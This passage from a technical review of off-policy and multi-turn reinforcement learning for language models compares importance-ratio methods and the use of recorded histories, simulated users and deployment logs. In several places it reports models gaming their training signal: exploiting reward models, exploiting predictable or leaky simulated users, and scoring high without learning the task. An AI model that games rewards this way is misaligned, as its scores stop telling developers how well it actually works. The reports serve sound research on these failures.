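The token ratio doesn't reflect how the probability of the rest of the reply has changed. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.1, clipping affects none of them, yet the whole reply has become about 13,800 times as likely. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a trade-off between the token ratio, which is biased but has low variance, and the full-reply ratio, which is unbiased but has high variance.

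### The Qwen team's first-order argument

If the reward scores the whole reply and the weights apply to single tokens, it isn't obvious that training still optimises the sequence-level reward. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, argue that it approximately does when the drift is small. The paper comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models. It writes each token's ratio to the logging policy as 1 + δ, where δ is small. Multiplying out the product and dropping every term that contains two or more δs gives

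Π (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σ δₜ

The full-reply objective multiplies the left-hand side by the reward R. The constant 1 has no gradient, and Σ δₜ has the same gradient as Σ ρₜ, so

∇E[R · Π ρₜ] ≈ ∇E[R · Σ ρₜ]

The right-hand side is REINFORCE with one importance weight per token. If 100 tokens all have δ = 0.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With δ = 0.01, the product is 2.70 and the approximation is 2. In practice, some δs are positive and others negative, which makes the error smaller.

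The approximation is first-order for the objective, but training uses the gradient. The two gradients are guaranteed to match only when the policies are identical, and even a small drift causes an error roughly proportional to it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that for each reply the error is at most

|A| · (exp(D) − 1) · Σ ‖∇ log π(yₜ)‖, where D = Σ |log ρₜ|

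If the log-ratios have an average size of 0.001, the middle factor is 0.11 for a 100-token reply and 54 for a 4,000-token reply. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that the same drift per token is much less safe in a long reply.

The Qwen team tested the argument on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on 90 competition problems. To make the software mismatch severe, they generated replies with 8-bit arithmetic and trained with 16-bit arithmetic. Each update used 1,024 replies.

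With fresh samples, the basic policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable and the most accurate. The ratios corrected only for the software mismatch here, but training collapsed quickly without them. Dividing each reply's objective by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is expected from the first-order argument, because the division changes the relative weight of long and short replies.

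The researchers then made two, four or eight updates per batch. Stable training required both clipping and "routing replay", which records the experts that processed each token and uses the same ones during the update. Leaving out either one made training collapse early with two or four updates. Replaying the training software's choice of experts worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying the generating software's choice worked better with four or eight. Once training was stable, fresh and reused samples led to similar peak accuracy, so the benefit of reusing samples was faster training.

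These results are consistent with the argument but do not prove it, since clipping could stabilise training for other reasons. Routing replay with fresh samples is a partial counterexample because it reduced the software mismatch but did not improve accuracy. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the bias from forcing the model to use experts it would not otherwise have used.

### One ratio per reply: GSPO

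In July 2025, the Qwen team had introduced a different solution, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). *SSPO* (2025) gives its ratio as

s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It replaces ρ in the clipped objective, so clipping keeps or drops a whole reply. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the appeal: the reward scores a complete reply, so it is natural to measure drift for the complete reply as well.

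For the reply whose 100 tokens all have a ratio of 1.1, s is 1.1, while the exact weight is 13,800. Taking the root makes the weight manageable, but s no longer corrects for the difference between the policies. In the illustration above, s for a 4,000-token reply has a standard deviation of only 0.0008, so almost every reply gets nearly the same weight. The clipping range therefore has to be narrow. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) uses a range of 0.002 on either side of 1 for GSPO, while GRPO's lower limit is 0.2 below 1.

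Because its weights are so close to 1, GSPO may work mainly as a filter that removes replies whose probability has already moved far enough. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without GSPO's weights, keeping the clipping in both cases. The reward curves mostly overlapped, which is consistent with weights near 1 having little effect on the updates, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

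### Different rules for good and bad replies: TOPR

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, uses the importance weight only as a brake on negative updates, which are what makes Swift risky on a fixed dataset. Its weight for a reply is

1, if the reward is positive

min(π(y | x) / μ(y | x), 1), if the reward is negative

The reward here can be negative because developers assign −1 to failures or subtract a baseline. Good replies get ordinary reward-weighted fine-tuning. For a bad reply, the updates that lower its probability weaken as the reply becomes rarer. In the parcel example, reply A has a probability of 0.6 in the records. Once training has cut that to 0.006, A's weight is 0.006/0.6 = 0.01, whereas Swift would keep lowering A's probability at full strength.

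No weight exceeds 1, so a single reply cannot dominate through its ratio, but this introduces bias. Good replies still count according to how often the logging policy produced them, as in Refit, unless the developer collects new samples. Long failed replies may also receive almost no weight. In the illustration above, the median weight for a failed reply of 4,000 tokens would be 0.007.

Later work supports treating failures separately. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, found that replies with below-average rewards dominate the gradient in off-policy training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse specifically to the tokens in those replies that have already become much less likely under the current policy. In its experiments, widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 led to strong learning from stale data at first, which suggests that the old samples were still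 informative and that a small group of updates caused the collapse.

### Samples that are 256 updates old

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested much staler data. They stored each batch of replies and trained on it once, 256 updates later. Clipped GRPO learned more slowly on this data and reached a lower final accuracy. Without clipping, accuracy was much higher at first, sometimes matching training on fresh samples, and then collapsed.

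On a 32-billion-parameter model, clipping affected 1.22% of tokens with stale data and 0.05% with fresh data. Even the higher rate can matter because clipping mostly affects tokens where the model is uncertain what to write next. These often include words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify".

The researchers' method, M2PO, replaces the fixed limit on each ratio with a limit on the average squared log-ratio:

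M₂ = average of (log ρ)²

It considers only tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, and drops those with the largest values until the average of the rest is at most 0.04. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical change of about 20% in a token's probability. It can therefore drop a few extreme tokens and keep those that changed moderately. The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Fresh" means at most three updates old.

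| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale | GSPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO with stale data beat GRPO with fresh data on five of the six models and performed about as well on a coding benchmark. Both comparisons change the algorithm as well as the data, so they don't show that stale samples are better than fresh ones.

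Zheng, Zhao and Chen also tried five earlier alternatives to GRPO's clipping, including TOPR and GSPO. Only GSPO stayed stable, but its accuracy was lower. None of the five was designed for data this old. Each score comes from the model's checkpoint with the best benchmark average, so a model that later collapsed can still have a respectable score.

### Prefix ratios and variance control

Lei and colleagues return to the question of what the exact weight for a single token should be. By the time the model chooses token t, the only text that matters is what it has written so far, so the correct weight is the prefix ratio:

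ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ

The prefix ratio fully corrects the mismatch between the old and current policies only if each token's advantage reflects how the current policy would finish the reply. In practice, the reward comes from an ending that the old policy wrote, so part of the mismatch remains. The ratio is also a product of per-token ratios, so it becomes unstable towards the end of long replies.

Their method, MinPRO, replaces everything before token t with the single smallest earlier ratio:

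weight = ρₜ × (smallest of ρ₁, …, ρₜ₋₁)

MinPRO gives less weight to all tokens that come after a token the current policy would almost never have written. It also caps the weight at 5 but, unlike GRPO, never drops a token's gradient for exceeding the limit. CISPO, an earlier method, applies the same kind of cap to the ordinary token ratio.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with samples of different ages. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

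| Method | 0–15 updates old | 32–47 updates old | 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

The choice of method hardly matters when samples are recent, but it makes a 13-point difference when they are 32 to 47 updates old. MinPRO's lead over M2PO is small. With samples 256 to 271 updates old, it still scored 57.2.

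The researchers also replaced the minimum with other summaries of the prefix, using samples 64 to 79 updates old. The full product, which is the theoretically correct weight, scored 52.7, the lowest of the four versions, while the geometric mean scored 57.3. A biased weight with low variance worked better than the correct one, at least on replies of this length.

Huang and colleagues instead keep full-reply weights and make the rest of the update less sensitive to them. Their method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when only a few replies dominate the batch:

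learning rate = usual rate × √(current effective share / effective share with fresh samples)

If the effective share falls from 80% to 20%, the learning rate halves. VCPO also changes the baseline it subtracts from each reward, replacing the plain average with one that weights each reply by w² · ‖g‖², where w is the reply's importance weight and g is the gradient of its log-probability. The replies that could disturb the update most therefore influence the baseline most.

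In a test where the model solved mathematics problems over several turns using software tools, VCPO trained on samples up to two updates old. It matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105, while training with capped full-reply weights collapsed.

High variance may not be the only cause of collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that runs with different random seeds had nearly identical training curves and then all collapsed in the same batch. If the cause were a few replies that happened to dominate the gradient, we would expect the timing to vary more between seeds.

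### Asynchronous training of a chatbot

Noukhovitch and colleagues first measured how well different algorithms tolerate old samples when summarising Reddit posts. They generated between 1 and 64 small batches at a time and made one update on each. PPO did best with fresh samples but got much worse as the number of batches grew. Online DPO was the most robust, and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Larger policies tolerated old samples better, but the size of the reward model made no difference.

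Online DPO does not use importance weights to correct for the age of its samples, but a judgement that one reply is better than another stays true after the policy changes. Comparing replies seems to matter, because supervised training on only the better reply of each pair was not robust.

For the chatbot, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations. GPT-4o compared replies to produce preference data for a reward model, which then ranked new pairs of replies during training. One run waited for each batch before updating, while the other generated the next batch as it trained on the previous one, so its samples were one update old.

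| Training | Win rate against human-written replies | Compute time | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 31.8% | – | 198 |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 230 | 286 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 142 | 291 |

Asynchronous training took 38% less time and reached the same win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. This is good evidence that a lag of one update is harmless in single-reply chat, but little evidence about lags of dozens or hundreds. GPT-4o also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the win rate is not independent evidence that people would prefer the chatbot.

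To speed up training further on the summarization task, the researchers generated four replies per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and the worst. With the largest model, this method reached the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast, but the policy moved further from its starting point.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* also covers preference tuning, alongside mathematics and automated searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. It reports better results than Online DPO and other strong baselines, and speedups of four times or more.

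### From mathematics to conversation

The stability results for the Qwen model, M2PO, MinPRO and VCPO come almost entirely from tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics, with one coding test for M2PO. The arithmetic of the ratios should carry over to conversation, because it depends on how many tokens the model writes and how far their probabilities have moved. The software mismatch should carry over too. The limit on how old samples can be may not carry over, because chatbots usually learn from a reward model, which they can over-optimise.

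Single replies in chat are easier to reweight than long mathematical solutions. Under the assumptions of the illustration above, a 290-token reply, about the average length in the chatbot experiment, would leave an effective share of 48%, so exact weights might be usable for a reward that scores one reply to a fixed history. If the reward scores a conversation with ten such replies, the exact weight covers 2,900 tokens of the model's text and the effective share falls to 0.07%.

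Training on conversations with people would also make the samples older. Zheng, Zhao and Chen cite software-engineering tasks in which a single attempt can take more than 100 minutes, and a person may take longer than that to answer one message. The model could go through many updates before the conversation ends and its reward arrives.

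## Fixed conversation histories against simulated users

Developers can avoid reweighting whole conversations by treating each recorded history as fixed and training only the next reply. The customer-service experiments did this, and so does preference optimisation on dialogues that end in two alternative replies. In use, however, the model has to continue conversations shaped by its own earlier replies.

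Suppose human agents always ask for the order number first. A model trained on their conversations learns what to say once the customer has given the number. If the model sometimes skips the question, it soon has an impatient customer and no order number, a situation missing from the records. When a human agent has carefully handled the earlier turns and the model writes only the last reply, a high reward for that reply is weak evidence of how the model's own conversation would have ended.

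### How far the histories can drift apart

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this mismatch can matter. They compare a trained policy π with the logging policy μ when both talk to the same users for H turns, with a reward between −R and R at each turn.

Write εₜ for the distance between the two policies' replies at turn t. This is the sum, over all possible replies, of the absolute difference in probability, averaged over the histories that μ produces. A distance of 0.02 means that π has moved 1% of the probability from some replies to others. Write Δₜ for the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies have reached. Both start from the same point, so Δ₀ is zero. Users react in the same way to the same history, so each turn adds at most that turn's difference in replies:

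Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ

The expected reward at turn t can differ by at most R · (Δₜ + εₜ). Adding up the turns gives

|J(π) − J(μ)| ≤ R · Σ (H − t) · εₜ, with t from 0 to H − 1

Early deviations count most because they affect every later turn. With ten turns and a deviation of 0.02 at each, the total rewards can differ by up to 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1.1 times the maximum reward for one turn. If the histories did not shift, the limit would be 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The error from evaluating the new policy on recorded histories could therefore be up to the difference, 0.9.

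This is an upper limit that a real conversation would reach only if every deviation led to the worst possible outcome. The formula limits improvements as well as losses, since a better policy must also differ from the old one. It also treats every rewording as a different reply, although most customers would react to it in the same way, so the distance between whole replies can be large after substantial training. When that distance is above about 0.36 per turn, the limit for ten turns exceeds the largest possible difference and provides no information.

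The experiments in the same paper give a reward only at the end, where the same steps give a bound of R · Σ εₜ. This is 0.2 in the example, and it grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. However, it is a larger share of the maximum reward, at 0.2 out of 1 compared with 1.1 out of 10.

Training with a simulated user removes the mismatch, because the model leads every conversation itself. However, the simulator may not react as people do. If δₜ is the distance between the next messages of real and simulated users after the same history, the error has a limit of the same form:

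|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R · Σ (H − t) · δₜ

A simulator that deviates by 0.02 per turn could therefore also misjudge a ten-turn conversation by 1.1. The theory alone favours neither method. Recorded histories can contain messages from real people, but the replies come from another speaker, whereas a simulator lets the model give its own replies to artificial messages.

### Calibrated Interactive RL

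Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, on two tasks. In one, the model helps a user revise a document, and the reward is the BLEU overlap between the final version and a reference text. In the other, it tutors a student through a hard mathematics problem, and the reward is 1 if a language-model judge accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

They used GRPO to train models in three ways. The first model continued recorded conversation histories. The second talked to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was only prompted to play the user. The third used the full method, Calibrated Interactive RL, in which they first fine-tuned this simulator on the user's side of 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. They also trained a version of CollabLLM, an earlier method, using DPO on recorded conversations.

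| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 33.1 | 82.3 |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

In mathematics, training with the prompted simulator beat training on recorded histories by 4.3 points, and calibrating the simulator added another 2.2. In editing, the calibrated simulator beat recorded histories by 0.8, which is less than the variation between runs, and training with the prompted simulator left the model considerably worse than it was without training.

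The researchers do not explain this drop, but they note that prompted simulators can accept wrong answers and reveal the target too early. A model can learn to exploit both faults. The second is the more plausible cause here, because the editing reward depends on the final document and not on the user's approval. The simulator can see the reference text, and a model that receives parts of it can score well without learning to find out what the user wants.

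The paper describes the calibration data as human, but Qwen3-235B wrote the user messages, so calibration brought the simulator closer to another language model. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers, and no person took part. The results therefore show that training with a simulator that resembles the test user helps, but not that the calibrated simulator resembles people. The recorded histories also came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, so comparing them with the calibrated simulator is a fairer test of history mismatch.

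### Simulated users and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of the customer, using 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

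In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with a language model role-playing the user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

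The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator learned skills that did not transfer. Language-model judges gave it 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator brought a significant improvement, but using one for the role-playing simulator did not.

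Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on recorded histories from real users. On WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, it won 57% to 63% of comparisons with assistants trained with role-playing users, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench tests single replies to recorded histories, the same task this assistant was trained on. In full conversations with five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. The people in the study did not try the assistant trained on recorded histories, which would have been the most important comparison. Still, the benchmark results suggest that real histories can be better training material than a poor simulator.

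A predictable simulator is easier to exploit. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned a higher training reward than one trained with a more varied user, but became worse at the tasks. Making the simulated user less informative does not necessarily help. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with users who sent incomplete messages served such users no better than agents trained with complete messages.

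Making the simulated user more realistic would not fix a faulty reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a dialogue model that wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far. The dialogue model still exploited the reward model, partly with the same tricks it had learned from single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

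A more demanding way to improve a simulator is to train it against a detector. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a simulator on real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. They then trained a detector to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and used DPO to make the simulator favour the user messages that looked most real to the detector. They measured how often each of 14 versions of the chatbot gave problematic replies to simulated users and to real users. The correlation between the two rates was 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after two rounds of training against the detector. They have not yet used the simulator to train a chatbot.

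Calibrated Interactive RL and *MIMESIS* (2026), a similar method, freeze the simulator before training the model. As the model changes, the simulator has to answer replies unlike those in its training data, so history mismatch could affect the simulator too.

### REFUEL: two futures from one history

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's own histories with the algebra of DPO. In each round of its method, REFUEL, the current policy πₖ talks to a simulated user. The program then returns to a random turn, where the history is x and the policy wrote reply y. The policy writes an alternative reply y′, and the conversation continues to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations, giving R to the one with y and R′ to the one with y′.

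Each round aims for a policy with high Q-values that stays close to πₖ. The best such policy is proportional to πₖ · exp(Q/β), which is the KL-regularised optimum with πₖ as the reference model. Subtracting one reply's equation from the other's removes the unknown Z(x), as in DPO:

β · [log(π(y | x)/πₖ(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/πₖ(y′ | x))] = Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′)

The Q-values are unknown, but R − R′ equals their difference on average, because both conversations continue from the same history under the same policy. REFUEL therefore minimises the squared difference between the left-hand side and R − R′. The best fit under a squared loss is the average, so random variation between conversations averages out and the method needs no separate value network.

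This objective keeps the size of the reward difference, which a DPO label discards. Suppose asking for the order number leads to a total reward of 8 and apologising first leads to 6. With β = 4, the update is meant to multiply the odds of asking over apologising by exp(2/4), or about 1.65. If the rewards were 8 and 7.9, the factor would be about 1.03.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-it in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B-it simulating the user. The baselines in the table use the same squared loss but different training data. The figures are percentage win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4.

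| Training data | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, recorded last replies | 51.6 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Recorded history, new last replies | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Recorded history, new replies from a random turn to the end | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Own history, new last replies | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL (own history, new replies from a random turn to the end) | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

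Training on new last replies to recorded histories gave the best result at turn 1, where the model has not yet influenced the conversation. By turn 5, the win rate had fallen to 48.4%. Replacing the recorded histories with the model's own raised the turn-5 win rate to 57.8%, even though the loss was the same and training still covered only the last reply. This is good evidence that history mismatch matters. REFUEL's average lead of 2.4 points over the next-best methods is less certain, because each win rate comes from 500 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2 points.

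The same simulated user appeared in training and testing, which favours methods trained with it. In a second experiment, the user's messages came from recorded dialogues in a fixed order, whatever the model answered, so only the model's replies differed from the records. On dialogues between people and an AI assistant, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 79.6% for training on new last replies to recorded histories. On a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 70.4%. Fixed user messages are also artificial, because real people respond to what they read, but simulator errors cannot explain the difference.

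REFUEL still requires coverage even though it uses its own histories. Its theoretical guarantee applies only to comparisons with policies whose histories and replies the current policy already produces often enough.

### COBALT: when the next attempt can repair the last

Recorded histories are less of a problem in multi-turn programming. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a model writes a program, sees the result of one failed test and tries again. The reward for each attempt is the share of hidden tests it passes.

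For each problem, a reference model first produces 16 sequences of up to three attempts. COBALT keeps the sequences with at least one correct program and cuts them off at each turn to make partial histories. The model in training writes only the next program for each partial history, and GRPO uses that program's immediate reward. COBALT therefore trains on new replies to recorded histories, as did the baseline that lost its advantage over five turns in the REFUEL experiments.

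The method relies on a property called one-step recoverability. After submitting a bad program, the model can still submit a perfect one at the next turn, so a mistake loses at most one turn's reward. Formally, if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the advantage Q − V under the best policy must lie between −1 and 0 for every action.

This formal condition is too easy to meet in dialogue. If a conversation earns a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, no reply can reduce the reward by more than 1, so the condition holds even for a reply that makes the customer leave. Programming has the stronger property that earlier attempts don't limit how good the next one can be.

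Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on recoverability. If every policy stays within a KL divergence of η from the reference model, training on recorded histories loses at most a constant times T · √η in average reward per turn, where T is the number of turns. Like the bound on history mismatch, this one guarantees a small loss only if the policy changes little.

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, COBALT raised the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved by the end of the test from 32.3% to 38.5%. Two online methods, which generate complete multi-turn attempts throughout training, provide a comparison for the same base model:

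| Training | First attempt | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Online GRPO | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Online VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| COBALT | 26.8 | 34.9 |

COBALT scored lower at first but improved more when it revised its programs. The online methods' figures come from another paper that used different training data, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison. The results show that training on recorded beginnings can be competitive with online methods, but not that it is better.

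The gains also depended on how often the reference model had recovered, measured by the share of a problem's recorded sequences that contained a correct program. Training improved accuracy by 27 points on problems where this share was between 25% and 50%, but by only 6 points where it was below 25%.

Developers can also edit recorded histories. When the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that correct programs appeared to fail, the COBALT-trained Qwen3 8B model followed the false feedback, and its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over successive revisions. They then added false test results to some of the recorded histories and trained again. The new model's accuracy rose by 2.8 points over the revisions, to 50.5%. A developer could similarly prepare a customer support model for customers' mistakes by adding such mistakes to some of the recorded histories.

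### Which conversations can recover

Some conversations resemble programming in that the model can make a complete new attempt at every turn. If a user wants a better cover letter, for example, a poor draft wastes only a little of their time, and the model can write another. Training on recorded histories should do relatively little harm in these conversations if the user is patient.

In other conversations, one reply can rule out the best outcomes. In the parcel example, the customer leaves after the agent refers them to the carrier. A seller who has offered a bicycle for $80 can hardly ask for $120 in the next message. A support agent may be unable to restore an order it cancelled by mistake. A model that continues a competent person's conversations in training may never learn to avoid these errors, because the person has already avoided them.

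The model must also be able to recover from its mistakes. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues published, the untrained model misread a formula with nested square roots and repeated the mistake over 14 turns, although the simulated student kept correcting it. A good tutor could have recovered in one reply. COBALT's records include failed attempts by a model much like the one in training, so the model can practice recovering from mistakes it is likely to make. Records from skilled human agents contain fewer such mistakes.

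Training on immediate rewards also undervalues questions. In programming, the model gets test results whatever it does, but in conversation it often has to ask for the information it needs. Asking "What is your order number?" doesn't solve the user's problem, so a reward for that reply alone could be zero, even if the answer lets the model solve it two turns later. REFUEL can credit the question because it continues each conversation to the end, but this requires a simulated user.

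As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real history and simulating only a few further turns, so that the simulator's errors have less time to build up. At a deviation of 0.02 per turn, the error is at most 0.12 times the maximum reward per turn for three simulated turns, compared with 1.1 times for ten. One baseline in the REFUEL experiments similarly continued recorded histories from a random turn. It did better than training only the last reply on those histories, but its average win rate was below REFUEL's.

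## Learning from the logs of deployed assistants

The logs of a deployed assistant record how real people responded, which a simulator can only imitate. However, they contain only one continuation of each conversation, and most users never rate a reply. Developers therefore have to infer rewards from later turns, complaints, purchases or the occasional click on a heart or thumb icon.

### Learn-to-Ask: the rest of the dialogue as an answer key

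*Grounded in Reality* (2025) uses recorded medical conversations in which human experts asked people about their symptoms. Its method, Learn-to-Ask, trains a model without a simulated user to choose useful questions and to stop asking once it has enough information.

Learn-to-Ask cuts each conversation at every turn. A language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the information the expert went on to collect. If the list contains items, such as fever and allergies, the model in training should continue, and a second language model grades its question by how well it targets any one of them. If the list is empty, the model should stop. The method multiplies the question's score by the score for the decision to continue, so a good question can't make up for a wrong decision.

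Every turn gets its own reward, so credit for the outcome doesn't have to be divided among the turns. But the reward measures agreement with the expert, not whether the advice helped. It resembles the customer-service reward for matching an agent's reply, except that the comparison is with what the expert found out over several turns instead of the wording of one message.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded histories.

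| Training | Average question score | Questions with a perfect score | Correct decisions to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 13% | 16% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 8% | 74% |
| DPO | 0.42 | 5% | 36% |
| Learn-to-Ask (GRPO) | 0.67 | 41% | 93% |
| Without the question reward | 0.52 | 19% | 87% |
| Without the stopping reward | 0.63 | 34% | 2% |

Training on each reward mainly improved the skill that reward measured. Learn-to-Ask's lead over the other methods is less informative, because the test uses the same kind of score that Learn-to-Ask is trained on. The DPO baseline was also weak, because its training pairs matched the expert's reply with an irrelevant one from the untrained model.

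The developers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on over 100 times as much data and released it in Medication AI Assistant, a service with thousands of daily users that recommends over-the-counter medicines. A four-week A/B test compared the new model with the previous one. The new model collected complete information 93% of the time, and 88% of its questions were good. The paper doesn't give these figures for the control group, so they don't show an improvement.

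Conversations with the new model led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as past conversations in a parallel service staffed by people. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in customers or time period may explain part of the result, and a purchase doesn't show that the medicine was the right one. *Grounded in Reality* describes the model as superior to human experts in its abstract and as comparable to them in its conclusion, but the evidence doesn't establish either claim.

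The model also picked up the experts' habits, such as finishing in three to five turns. If an expert never asked about allergies, the model gets no reward for asking about them, however important the question is. The researchers propose a penalty for omitting such safety questions but have not tested it.

### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction: complaints become comparisons

Most assistants have no expert dialogues to learn from, but their logs do contain users' complaints. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of user messages repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

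Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction has two versions. In the first, when a user criticises a reply, the model rewrites it using the user's follow-up, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model should then learn to include in its first reply what the user had to ask for. The second version handles requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies to each request, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. Both versions use a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

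OpenAI's o3 compared the replies with ChatGPT's originals:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Feedback and personas both helped, but most of the improvement came from training that used neither. The complaints alone were also poor training material. Without a reward model to filter the rewrites, the gain on this test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time.

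To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its recorded replies with new ones from Llama. The users' follow-up messages were therefore reactions to replies no longer in the data. A user's request for statistics, for example, may now follow a reply that already contains them. Filtering may remove some of these mismatches, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when users criticise the model's own replies.

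In a further experiment on reasoning, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution had gone wrong. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they propose this without testing it.

### Iterative PPO: conversation-level values between releases

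A complaint usually concerns the last reply, but a purchase may depend on something the assistant wrote ten turns earlier. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses delayed outcomes like purchases in a method first called Iterative PPO and now IterPO. The method fits the common commercial practice of deploying a chatbot, collecting a batch of conversations, retraining the model and deploying it again.

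After each batch, the method labels every logged reply with the total reward that followed it. A model trained on these labels estimates Q under the deployed policy π. Ordinary single-reply training with PPO or GRPO then uses Q as its reward model. Unlike REFUEL, the method needs only one continuation of each conversation.

Improving single replies in this way also improves whole conversations. Write A(h, y) for the advantage of reply y after history h under the old policy π. For a new policy π′,

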